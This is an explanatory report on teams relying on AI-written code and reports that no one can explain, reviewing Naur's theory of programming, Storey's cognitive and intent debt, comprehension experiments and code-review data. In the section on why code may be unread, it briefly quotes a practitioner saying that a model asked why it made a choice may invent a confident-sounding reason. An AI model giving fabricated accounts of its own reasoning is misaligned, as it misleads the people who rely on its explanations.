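# Dependence on AI-generated code and reports that no one on a team can explain

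## What does it mean that no one on a team can explain an AI-generated output?

Many teams now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write code, analyses and reports. Sometimes the code runs or the report reads well, but no one on the team can explain why it was written that way, when it would be wrong, or how to change it without breaking something else. Software researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between what a team understands about its work and what it needs to understand. The term is adapted from "technical debt", which refers to flaws in code that make later changes harder.

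In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, describes a student team that was building a software product in her semester-long entrepreneurship course. Around week eight, the team stalled, and simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, meaning messy code, hurried work and shortcuts. When Storey went through the problem with them, they found that no one could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together, and no one had written the reasons down. This is a teacher's account of one team, and Storey does not say how much of its code an AI system wrote, so it illustrates the condition without showing what caused it.

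### Four things to explain

Explaining an output can mean saying what it does, why it is that way, when it would be wrong, or how to change it safely. A team may be able to explain one of these but not the others.

Suppose an AI assistant has written a billing function for a company that sells a $30 monthly subscription, paid in advance. When a customer cancels, the function divides the monthly price by 30 and multiplies the result by the number of days used. Anyone who reads code can see this, but the code does not show why the function uses 30 when months differ in length. The customer contract may define a month as thirty days, or 30 may just have been a common choice in the code from which the model learned. A customer who cancels on 31 July is charged $31 for a $30 plan, and one who cancels on 28 February is charged $28. A test that uses only June dates would not reveal these differences,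 because June has 30 days. Whether the July and February charges are errors depends on the contract, so a team that cannot explain why the function uses 30 also cannot tell when it is wrong.

Suppose a programmer replaces 30 with the actual number of days in the month. To do this safely, she must know that a separate refund function still subtracts the days used from 30. If she doesn't, and a customer leaves after ten days of July, the company will record $9.68 earned and $20.00 refunded, leaving 32 cents of the original $30 unaccounted for.

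A market report works in much the same way. Suppose an AI-written report values a country's home battery market at €200 million, projects growth of 12 percent a year to about €281 million in three years, and recommends entry because the market will pass €250 million. Every director can repeat this, but fewer could say where the 12 percent comes from. It might be based on average recent sales or taken from a trade magazine. If a government subsidy drove those sales and ends next year, growth might be 5 percent, the market would reach only about €232 million, and the reason for entry would no longer hold. Whoever corrects the growth rate must also find the hiring plan six pages later, which assumes a €281 million market.

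### A program as a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce knowledge, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it corresponds to and justify why each piece is what it is. When someone demands a change, she can see which existing facility it resembles, and so where the change belongs. These abilities cover most of what was needed in the billing example. Naur does not list knowledge of a program's limits separately, though he does want newcomers to discuss those limits with people who already have the theory.

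His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend the compiler, so the group that wrote it gave them annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that didn't use features the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. These additions would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The original developers saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without the original developers' advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

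Naur adds a second case, an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code, while other groups regularly ran into difficulties despite having documentation and full guidance. Both cases, which Naur either experienced himself or heard about from others, are good evidence that a team can have thorough documentation and still misunderstand a design. They are much weaker evidence for his strongest claim, that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

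Naur also said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. The program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and no one can respond intelligently. Storey's students had reached the same point even though their whole team was still together. With AI-written code, a program can work without any person ever having held its theory, a case Naur did not discuss. His notion of a theory is broad enough to cover reports too, since he applied it even to planning where to put furniture.

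### Three layers and their debts

Storey builds on Naur and treats a software system as three layers, each of which can carry its own debt. Technical debt is in the code and its structure, and cognitive debt is in the shared understanding of the people who work on the system. Intent debt is in artifacts such as specifications and records of decisions. It builds up when no one writes down the goals, constraints and reasons behind the system, or when the record gets lost or out of date.

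The billing function could have all of these at once. Writing the number 30 separately in two functions is a technical flaw, and if no one knows about the second copy, that is cognitive debt. If the thirty-day rule comes from a contract that neither the code nor any nearby document mentions, that is intent debt. Cleaning up the code would remove the duplicate, but the team still wouldn't know about the contract.

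The debts also make each other worse. A newcomer who finds no record of a system's purpose cannot form a correct mental model of it, the working picture of how it behaves and why that people use to predict what a change will do. Developers with poor mental models make poor changes, and the messy code that results is harder to understand. Storey worries that AI tools can reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while producing code faster than people come to understand it. A codebase could then get cleaner while its team understood it less. Storey argues for this from examples and earlier research, but does not measure the three debts in real teams.

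### How much understanding is enough

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which describes an experiment on how well people understand code written with the help of large language models, separates two uses of the term "cognitive debt". Kosmyna and colleagues applied it to individuals, in a study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, while Storey applies it to teams. The team sense is the useful one for code that no one can explain, because a person's mental effort may fall without harming the team if a colleague knows what that person does not.

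Storey calls cognitive debt an erosion of shared understanding, which suggests that the understanding once existed. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It defines the debt as the accumulated gap between what an individual or team understands about the software and what they need to understand for current or future work on it. Storey is a co-author, so this is more a refinement of her idea than an independent alternative. The new definition covers code that no one ever understood, and it makes the debt depend on the task. Code that no one understands carries almost no debt in a prototype the team will soon throw away, but might carry a great deal in a payment system.

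No developer understands all of a large system, and teams get by because someone knows the database, someone else knows billing, and everyone knows whom to ask. For Tavantzis and colleagues, the problem starts when no one on the team can fill a gap in someone's knowledge. If Ana supervised the AI that wrote the billing function and can explain the code, the team has no debt there, though it relies heavily on Ana. If she accepted the code after a glance, the others may assume she understands it and not find out otherwise until someone has to change it.

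The definition's weak spot is the word "future". The understanding a team will need depends on changes no one has asked for yet, so any estimate of the debt is partly a forecast. Some practitioners go further and argue that people often do not need this understanding at all, just as managers have always had to trust their staff.

### Unread, not unreadable

When no one on a team can explain an AI-generated output, the reason is that no one has examined it well enough. The output is ordinary code or prose, unlike the AI model that produced it, which is a very large set of numbers. Even the model's developers cannot in general tell from those numbers why it gives one answer and not another. But the billing function is only a few lines long, and a competent programmer could work out in minutes what it does and on which dates it gives odd results. She could also check the market report against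 its sources, if it has any. Storey writes in her blog post that AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human input) may write code that is easy to understand, and the humans may still "have simply lost the plot".

The main limit of reading the code is that it may not reveal why a choice was made. A person who chose the number 30 probably had a reason that someone could ask for, but if a model chose it, the only reason may lie in the model's internal numbers, where no one can find it. The team can ask the model, but it may "invent a confident-sounding reason", as one practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review put it. The team can instead decide for itself whether 30 is right under the contract and write that down, which gives the code a justification it didn't have before.

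### Old code, libraries and copied snippets

Programmers worked with code they did not understand long before AI. They inherited old systems from people who had left, built on libraries (packages of ready-made code), and pasted in answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Storey, like Tavantzis and colleagues, says that cognitive debt is not new, but that AI changes the speed and scale at which it builds up.

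AI-written code also differs from libraries and copied snippets in who understood it in the first place. A library usually has maintainers who know how it works and repair it, so a programmer can use it without knowing its internals. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building*, a practitioner's notes on Naur, remarks that its author doesn't need that knowledge for code he isn't maintaining. A copied snippet usually had an author who knew what it was for, even if the person who pasted it did not. With AI-written code, the team is the maintainer, and there may be no author who understood the code. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues observes that colleagues normally trust whoever wrote a piece of code to understand it, and that this is no longer safe. Another says that when a senior engineer leaves, their knowledge survives in memory, notes and chat history,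 whereas the knowledge in an AI coding session is gone when the session ends.

The difference between AI-generated and human-written code can be overstated. Human-written code can be nearly as hard to explain when its author left ten years ago without leaving notes, and a saved AI session can provide a record of how the code was produced. Some readers of Storey's posts, including Michael Würsch, replied that the problem is a failure of ordinary engineering discipline, which clear specifications and rigorous reviews should prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back if their understanding is to keep up.

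### How much code AI writes

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. The figure had been 25 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai has since called the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, as Hindustan Times reported in *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

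Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported an even higher share in the documents for its stock market listing. It said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that each engineer's average daily volume of code over the preceding three months was more than 45 times that of 2024. These figures appear in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

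These figures come from Google and Anthropic themselves, and both companies sell AI that writes code. Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution", and it warns that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics, as Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Two AI developers are also a poor guide to what happens at a bank or a hospital. The main limitation is that the percentages count who or what wrote the code and do not measure how much of it people understand. Google's engineers approve what the AI generates, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. An engineer who approves a change may have worked through every line or only checked that the tests passed, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two.

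## How much less do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

People who produce code with an AI chatbot seem to understand it somewhat less well than code they write themselves, but much better than code they have never seen. This is the main result of an experiment reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* by Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig, software researchers at two German universities. Results varied more widely across four other experiments with programmers. In one, students who had used a coding agent could barely recognise their own program, while in two others average understanding was about the same with and without AI. The results differ largely because the researchers asked about different things and some participants left far more of the work to the AI than others.

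### Finding planted faults

Oertel and colleagues studied 35 people, including students, academic staff and professional developers. The experiment used three short Java programming exercises: removing the final line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one exercise by hand, solved another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. In this crossover design, each person served as their own comparison. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and which exercise went with each, so that an easy exercise would not favour one way of working. Participants read each description before they learned whether they could use the chatbot, so they had no reason to skim it. Every solution had to pass the researchers' tests.

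Participants did not know that a comprehension test would follow. The experimenter planted faults in the code by hand, for example by negating a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. In the billing function described earlier, such a fault might be dividing by 31 instead of 30. Participants then received the description and the altered code and, without other help, marked every fault they could find. Their own code and the chatbot code each had four faults, and the unseen code, which the researchers had prepared, had five.

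| | Own code | Chatbot code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marks placed where there was no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found faults that people said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |

The times per fault come from a statistical model that adjusts for the exercise, the order, and each person's skill and experience. They are lower than the plain averages (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds) because the model gives less weight to a few very slow searches. Participants took 2.68 times as long per fault in unseen code as in their own, which is 168 percent longer. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison and gives the difference as 268 percent.

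The gap in understanding between chatbot code and hand-written code is fairly small. Participants missed 28 of 140 faults in the chatbot code and 16 of 140 in their own. They needed about 22 percent less time per fault in their own code, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 35 participants. Its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1 to 38 percent. The chatbot also saved participants about ten minutes of programming time, far more than the extra time they spent finding faults in its code.

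The difference between chatbot code and unseen code is larger and much more certain. Participants needed only about half as long per fault in the chatbot code. An AI model had also written the unseen solutions to two of the three exercises, so AI authorship alone does not explain why participants struggled with unseen code. They seem to have done better with the chatbot code because they had worked on it. They had written prompts, judged the answers and fitted them into a program, which gave them at least part of a mental model.

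### Memory and understanding

Oertel and colleagues chose fault-finding because they could give people the same kind of task in all three conditions and score it easily. They reason that a developer with a good mental model of the code will notice faults sooner. But a developer can also notice a fault just by remembering the original line.

Participants relied heavily on memory. They found 124 faults in their own code and said they remembered about 74 of them, leaving about 50 that they had to work out. In the chatbot code they found 112, of which they remembered about 38 and worked out about 74. So the advantage of hand-written code in this experiment came from remembering it, much as people remember less of the essays that AI writes for them. Working out fewer faults in their own code does not mean that participants reasoned about it less well, because they had no need to reason about lines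 they remembered. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have partly measured recall, but reply that people who rated their understanding of the code higher also found faults faster, and that memory and comprehension both matter when someone returns to code.

Remembering the code helps a maintainer with only some problems. The planted faults changed code that had passed the researchers' tests, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the change. If the AI made the mistake when it first wrote the code, the maintainer remembers the wrong line, and remembering it doesn't help her notice the mistake. She can also find a planted fault without knowing why the code is the way it is.

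The exercises were also small. Each solution was a single method, a named block of code that does one job, and participants searched it in the same session they produced it. Three participants said they saw little or no difference in their understanding of such short code but expected one in larger programs. The experiment cannot show whether they were right, or which kind of code people forget faster over weeks.

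For data protection reasons, the researchers ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on their own computers, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model failed in all ten of their trial attempts when given only the description of the grading exercise. Participants therefore often had to correct its code, which probably taught them something about it. They also used the model only through a chat window, whereas an agent edits files directly. The unequal numbers of planted faults are a lesser problem, because chatbot code and hand-written code had four each. Only the figures for unseen code are less comparable with the rest.

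### Students and a coding agent

The gap was much wider when an agent edited the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and summarised its changes. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only short, general snippets, so the student still had to write the program.

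Students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then answered questions about their own code without being able to see it, except for snippets included in some of the questions.

| What the students had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appeared in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Tell which of two equivalent snippets was theirs | 59% | 96% |
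| Say what a piece of their code was for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if it changed | 74% | 75% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where students who used agents did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when asked to recognise code they had submitted minutes earlier. Their weaker answers about the code's purpose matter more for a team, because a programmer can look up her code but still needs to know what it is for.

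The groups were almost equally good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved even though they did not know its code. The questions showed the relevant snippet, so a student with general knowledge of web pages might have figured out some answers on the spot. Either way, the result is a reason not to conclude that agent users understood less in every respect.

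The students also had 20 minutes to extend their websites by adding a new way of winning, colouring the symbols and building a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this, including the agent users, who did about as well as the others even though most had started from a more complete website. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the better starting code raised agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while their poorer comprehension lowered them by about 20. These estimates depend on correlations between the scores, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

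Part of the gap may exist because agent users had more code to remember. Their main program files averaged 125 lines, against 83 for chatbot users. The researchers adjusted for how well each website met the requirements and found that agent users still scored lower, but they did not adjust for code length. Another limitation is that an AI model wrote the questions, though the researchers checked samples from both groups and found them accurate and similar in difficulty.

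The study compares an agent with a restricted chatbot that left students to do most of the writing. The chatbot users were therefore closer to the people who wrote code by hand in Oertel and colleagues' study than to those who used a chatbot and could paste in a whole solution. The agent also copied in the code and made it fit, which Oertel's participants did themselves. These differences, together with the heavy use of recall questions, could explain much of why the students' gap was so large.

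### New libraries and existing programs

Someone may remember little of a particular program and still have learned the tools it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of learning with 52 software engineers who were new to Trio. Trio is a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits, for example, for a reply from a server. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to a group that could use an AI assistant or one that coded by hand, then quizzed both groups on what they had learned.

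The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the hand-coding group averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which sponsored the research and sells AI coding tools. The gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the hand-coding group's score, and a gap that large would be unlikely if the AI had made no difference (p = 0.01). The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the hand-coding group in about 25, a difference small enough to be chance.

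The scores differed most on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). PPC Land reports that participants without AI ran into about three errors each while working, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them may have taught people the concepts that the quiz later tested. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment similarly said that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for faults afterwards. When an assistant gets the code right the first time, people are spared the frustration but also get less practice fixing errors.

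Much professional programming consists of changing existing programs, and in this work the average loss of understanding is hard to find. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar sports website with 3,818 lines of code. The students spent up to 30 minutes on one feature without AI and up to 30 on another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the existing program, such as which function to inspect for a given fault or what would happen if someone removed a block of code.

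The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. But their comprehension scores were 48 percent with Copilot and 52 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. One student passed all 13 tests but got only 5 of 15 points for comprehension, and described the work as copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, which was correct.

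With only 15 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of understanding from using Copilot. All of the students worked without Copilot first, so they already knew something about the program by the time they used it. That might have hidden a loss, although they may also have been more tired by then. Even without AI, they got only about half of the points, so they had not gained much understanding to lose in half an hour.

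Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) also studied developers who were changing an unfamiliar program. Among 21 participants, they found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and without it, according to Oertel and colleagues. But individual developers differed widely, and Alakmeh and colleagues sorted them into personas based on how they typically relied on AI. "AI-steered" developers could complete the tasks with AI but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere, according to Tavantzis and colleagues.

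In both of these studies, people had to understand code that neither they nor the AI had written. Participants without AI therefore could not rely on remembering lines they had typed, which helped people who wrote code by hand in the fault-finding experiment. This may be the main reason the averages were so close.

### Delegating, writing and checking

How people used AI mattered in all five studies. Qiao and colleagues recorded the students' screens and compared the eight who understood the program best while using Copilot with the other seven. The better group went straight from writing or inserting code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, and the weaker group 2.3 times. Qiao and colleagues call this back-and-forth a verification loop. The better group also spent 21 percent of the session writing code, compared with 11 percent for the weaker group.

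The weaker group spent 24 percent of the session reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8 percent for the other group. People can read a long AI explanation without ever comparing it with the code, even if reading it feels like studying the program. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of people who used AI to help them understand code, describes this as displacement. One participant "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". Another found the AI's text excessive and said it left out vital information that the code would have given.

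After the experiment, Oertel and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among their participants. They measured how many lines of each final program came from the chatbot and how much of the task description the person had pasted into the prompts. People took longer to find faults if their programs had more chatbot lines or if they had pasted more of the description. When both were high, the slowdown was larger than the two separate effects would predict. Participants who rated themselves as more proficient with AI also took longer. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so its results are better treated as a hypothesis for another experiment than as confirmation.

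In Balepur and colleagues' study, about four fifths of the agent users' prompts copied the requirements. Students who copied them averaged 65 percent on the comprehension questions, while those who translated them into technical instructions averaged 74 percent. How students reviewed the agent's changes made a larger difference. Those who approved changes file by file averaged 78 percent, and those who let changes through by typing the next prompt averaged 62 percent. Even those who approved changes file by file scored below the average of the chatbot group, who had written most of the code themselves.

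In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who left all the coding to the AI were among those with low quiz scores. The Decoder reports that those who used the AI only for conceptual questions retained more of what they learned. They had the same assistant but still had to turn its explanations into a working program.

These comparisons cannot establish that checking AI code produces understanding, because the researchers assigned people to tools but let them choose how to use them. A strong programmer may check more because she knows what to look for, and she would probably score well anyway. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the students who reviewed file by file also had better scores on a web programming test taken beforehand. The link between reviewing and understanding remained when the researchers allowed for those scores, but only seven students had reviewed this way and only six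 had let changes through unread. To test whether checking improves understanding, an experiment would have to tell a random half of the participants to inspect every change, and then compare the groups.

Running tests does not seem to provide whatever benefit comes from checking code. In the fault-finding experiment, 27 of 35 participants ran the test suite when they used the chatbot and 25 did when they wrote by hand, yet they understood the chatbot code less well. A passing test shows that the code gave the right answer in one case, and a programmer can learn that without reading any of the code. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

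### Teams, months and current agents

None of the five experiments tested professional teams working with current agents for months. In the three described in most detail above, people worked alone, in sessions of about two hours, on programs they would never see again. The results therefore show what one person understands, but not how often a colleague could explain what that person didn't understand.

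It is also unclear how well developers would understand the code after several months. A developer who returns to the same program every week has many chances to learn it, even if an AI writes most of the changes. But she may also approve new code faster than she learns the existing code. The advantage of writing code by hand in the fault-finding experiment depended on fresh memories, so it may shrink as people forget what they wrote.

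These studies used older models than many teams use now. Balepur and colleagues' agent ran on a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and Oertel and colleagues' chatbot was weak enough that people often had to repair its work. A better model might widen the gap in understanding by giving people fewer reasons to open the code. Oertel and colleagues point out that it might also narrow the gap if its code came closer to what developers expect. Eight of their participants, mostly novices, said the generated code was hard to follow because it used unfamiliar functions or was more complex than they would have written.

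Surveys can cover ordinary work, but they record impressions. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that when they programmed with AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they had less control over its design and stepped through it less with a debugger, a tool for watching a program run line by line. Yet they reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs. About 64 percent of the students in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) agreed that they understand code they write themselves better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed. These answers fit the experiments on people's own code, but they do not show how much less people understand AI-generated code at work.

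The experiments also measured what people picked up when they had no particular reason to learn. Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their study, and only 16 percent of Balepur and colleagues' students expected to have to extend their website. Professionals usually know they may have to maintain the code they accept, which could make them read it more closely. Research on other kinds of mental work suggests that such expectations matter. In experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (cited by Oertel and colleagues), people who handed part of a task to an outside aid did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew about the test in advance, even though they still had to use the aid.

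## How does the gap build up across a team?

A team can lose its understanding of a system even when no one does anything unusual. One person accepts code that works, another approves it quickly and a third builds on it, each assuming that a colleague understands the rest. The experiments on individual programmers could not show this because the participants worked without colleagues. The evidence about teams comes from students' diaries, practitioners' articles and records of code review, and none of it measures a team's understanding directly.

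### One change, from request to repair

Suppose Ana, a developer at the subscription company described earlier, asks an agent to write the function that charges customers who cancel. The agent finds a help page in the company's files that describes a month as thirty days, and writes code that divides the price by 30. If Ana had written the function herself, she would have had to decide how long a month is, and she might have asked the finance department. The code now contains that decision, but no one on the team knows it had to be made.

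Ana cancels a test account in June, sees the right charge and opens a pull request. She knows that the function works in June, but not that it gives an odd result on the last day of July.

Ben, the reviewer, has eight other pull requests waiting. He sees tidy code and passing tests, and approves the change without a comment. If he had asked why the function uses 30, Ana would have had to find out, and both of them would have known. Instead, his approval gives the rest of the team the impression that two people understand the code.

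Ana then closes the agent's session. The session log lists the help page and a version using real month lengths that the agent tried and dropped. Unless someone saves the log, the team loses its only record of where the number came from. With a saved log, a colleague could at least use the list of files the agent opened to see where to look.

Over the next few months, colleagues ask agents to add refunds and a monthly revenue report. Each agent copies the 30 from the existing code. The number is now in three places, and no one knows that all three must match.

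Then Ana leaves the company. She never knew why the function uses 30, but she remembered that finance had asked for it after a dispute with a customer, and she knew whom to call in finance. No one else on the team knows either of these things.

In August a customer complains about a $31 charge. A new agent replaces 30 with the actual number of days in the month, the tests pass, and the team closes the complaint. The refund function still uses 30, so charges and refunds no longer always add up. If the contract does define a month as thirty days, the agent has also removed a correct rule. The repair also makes the rule harder to infer, because a careful reader could previously have noticed the same number in three places and guessed that it came from a common rule.

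### Accepted in one sprint, needed in the next

Students have described parts of this sequence in their own projects. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. Teams of four to six students spent eight weeks building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting, working in two-week periods called sprints. They could use any AI tools, and the diaries did not count towards their grades.

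Some students put AI-generated code into the project without understanding why it worked, then struggled in a later sprint when they had to change it. One wrote of having "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax of language". Others showed a chatbot a fragment of code without the rest of the project. The answers fit the fragment but not the project, and the students often lacked the knowledge to adapt them.

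Ahmad also describes students who turned to AI because they did not know enough and, for the same reason, could not tell when it was wrong. The more they relied on it, the less time they spent reading documentation and tracing errors, which would have taught them to spot its mistakes. Other students used the same tools to learn, asking for explanations of code they did not understand. One made sure generated code made sense by rewriting it before using it.

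The diaries show that these things happen, but not how often. They come from one course, and the students were describing themselves. Many were also beginners, so some of their trouble was with programming in general. One student's diary is also a poor guide to what a team knows, because a teammate may understand what that student doesn't. For example, one student got a long, useless answer from ChatGPT and then solved the problem with the team's help.

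### Causes that practitioners report

Tavantzis and colleagues studied how the gap arises in professional work by reviewing what practitioners had published about it. Between May and September 2026, they searched Google and sites such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit for texts that combined phrases like "cognitive debt" or "lack of understanding" with terms for AI-assisted programming. They also followed references and used an AI model to suggest more sources. Of 135 candidates, 92 passed a first screening. The researchers scored these on the author's expertise, evidence, objectivity, date and purpose, and kept the 76 that received at least half the points. Individual practitioners wrote 58 of these, and 11 came from companies or vendors. The researchers then extracted statements about how cognitive debt arises and grouped them into themes.

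Some of the causes are individual habits. Developers accept code because it appears to work, a habit some sources call cognitive surrender, and polished code makes them less suspicious. One practitioner described opening a tidy AI-assisted pull request: "My lizard brain whispers: 'This seems fine.'" Developers who let an agent write the code also miss what they would have learned by writing it themselves, as Ana did with the length of a month.

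The tools also contribute to the gap. Agents produce code faster than a team can understand it, and they lack the knowledge that team members share but have never written down. Instructions in ordinary language leave details unspecified, and a model fills these in with its own assumptions.

Review becomes a check on generated code instead of a conversation between developers, and developers do not write down the reasons for past decisions. Managers who reward output and set deadlines push developers to accept a solution rather than study it, because accepting it is quicker. Technical debt makes these problems worse, because once a team has merged unnecessarily complicated code, it is harder to see that the complication was never needed.

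Practitioners gave these explanations, and Tavantzis and colleagues did not test them. The researchers warn that their themes describe patterns in published accounts and cannot show how common any cause is, so they report no frequencies. The search terms also favoured people who already saw a problem, since a team that understood its AI-written code would have had little reason to publish an article about a lack of understanding. The accounts are also not fully independent of each other. Sixteen of them, the most in any month, appeared in March 2026, the month after Storey's blog post made the term "cognitive debt" popular, although the researchers left out texts that merely restated her view.

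### How review spreads knowledge

Researchers can measure changes in code review much better than changes in habits or pressure, because reviews leave records. Teams review code mainly to find faults. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by type. They found that reviews dealt with faults less than people expected, but also spread knowledge, kept people aware of their colleagues' work and produced alternative solutions.

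Dorner and Mendez (2025), in *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network*, calculated how far information could travel in this way. They simulated the best case, in which people pass on what they know at every review they take part in, using four weeks of review records from each of six companies and open-source projects. If Ana and Ben discuss a change on Monday, and Ben and Chen discuss another on Wednesday, something Ana knows can reach Chen through Ben, but something Chen first mentions on Wednesday cannot reach Ana that way because she and Ben have already talked.

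At the music company Spotify, the best-connected people could reach 85 percent of all participants within four weeks, and half of the participants could reach at least 72 percent. At Microsoft the maximum was 71 percent, or more than 26,000 people. These figures are upper limits, since people forget things and mention only some of what they know. The researchers also counted approving without a comment as taking part in a review. Ben's silent approval would therefore link him to Ana in the simulation, although neither told the other anything about the thirty-day month.

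*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to describe several ways a larger volume of code can weaken learning through code review. Reviewers with more code to read in the same time start to skim or lose the motivation to review well. If no one recorded what the code was meant to do, reviewers have to work out its purpose before they can judge whether it fulfils it. Reviewers who skim also learn less about the system, so they are less prepared to review the next change. Automated reviewers clear the queue faster, but they bypass the exchange through which colleagues learn from each other.

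Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort a sample of 3,100 documents and then worked out by hand how the factors might affect each other. They offer the result as a theory for others to test. The theory is based on what practitioners argue, and some of the documents may be AI-written.

### What happened to review at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a customer-support software company whose output rose quickly. The company has several hundred engineers, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

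Active developers at the company opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably does not account for all of it. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

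| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

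The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew. The company had 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the review figures cover the same months, the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without any human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before. When a reviewer approves without comment, the author gets no questions and other colleagues have no discussion to read, though the reviewer may have read every line and had nothing to add.

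However, reviewers did not treat AI-written changes more casually than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The ones the company attributed to AI were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, received about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review. Human review had declined across the whole company.

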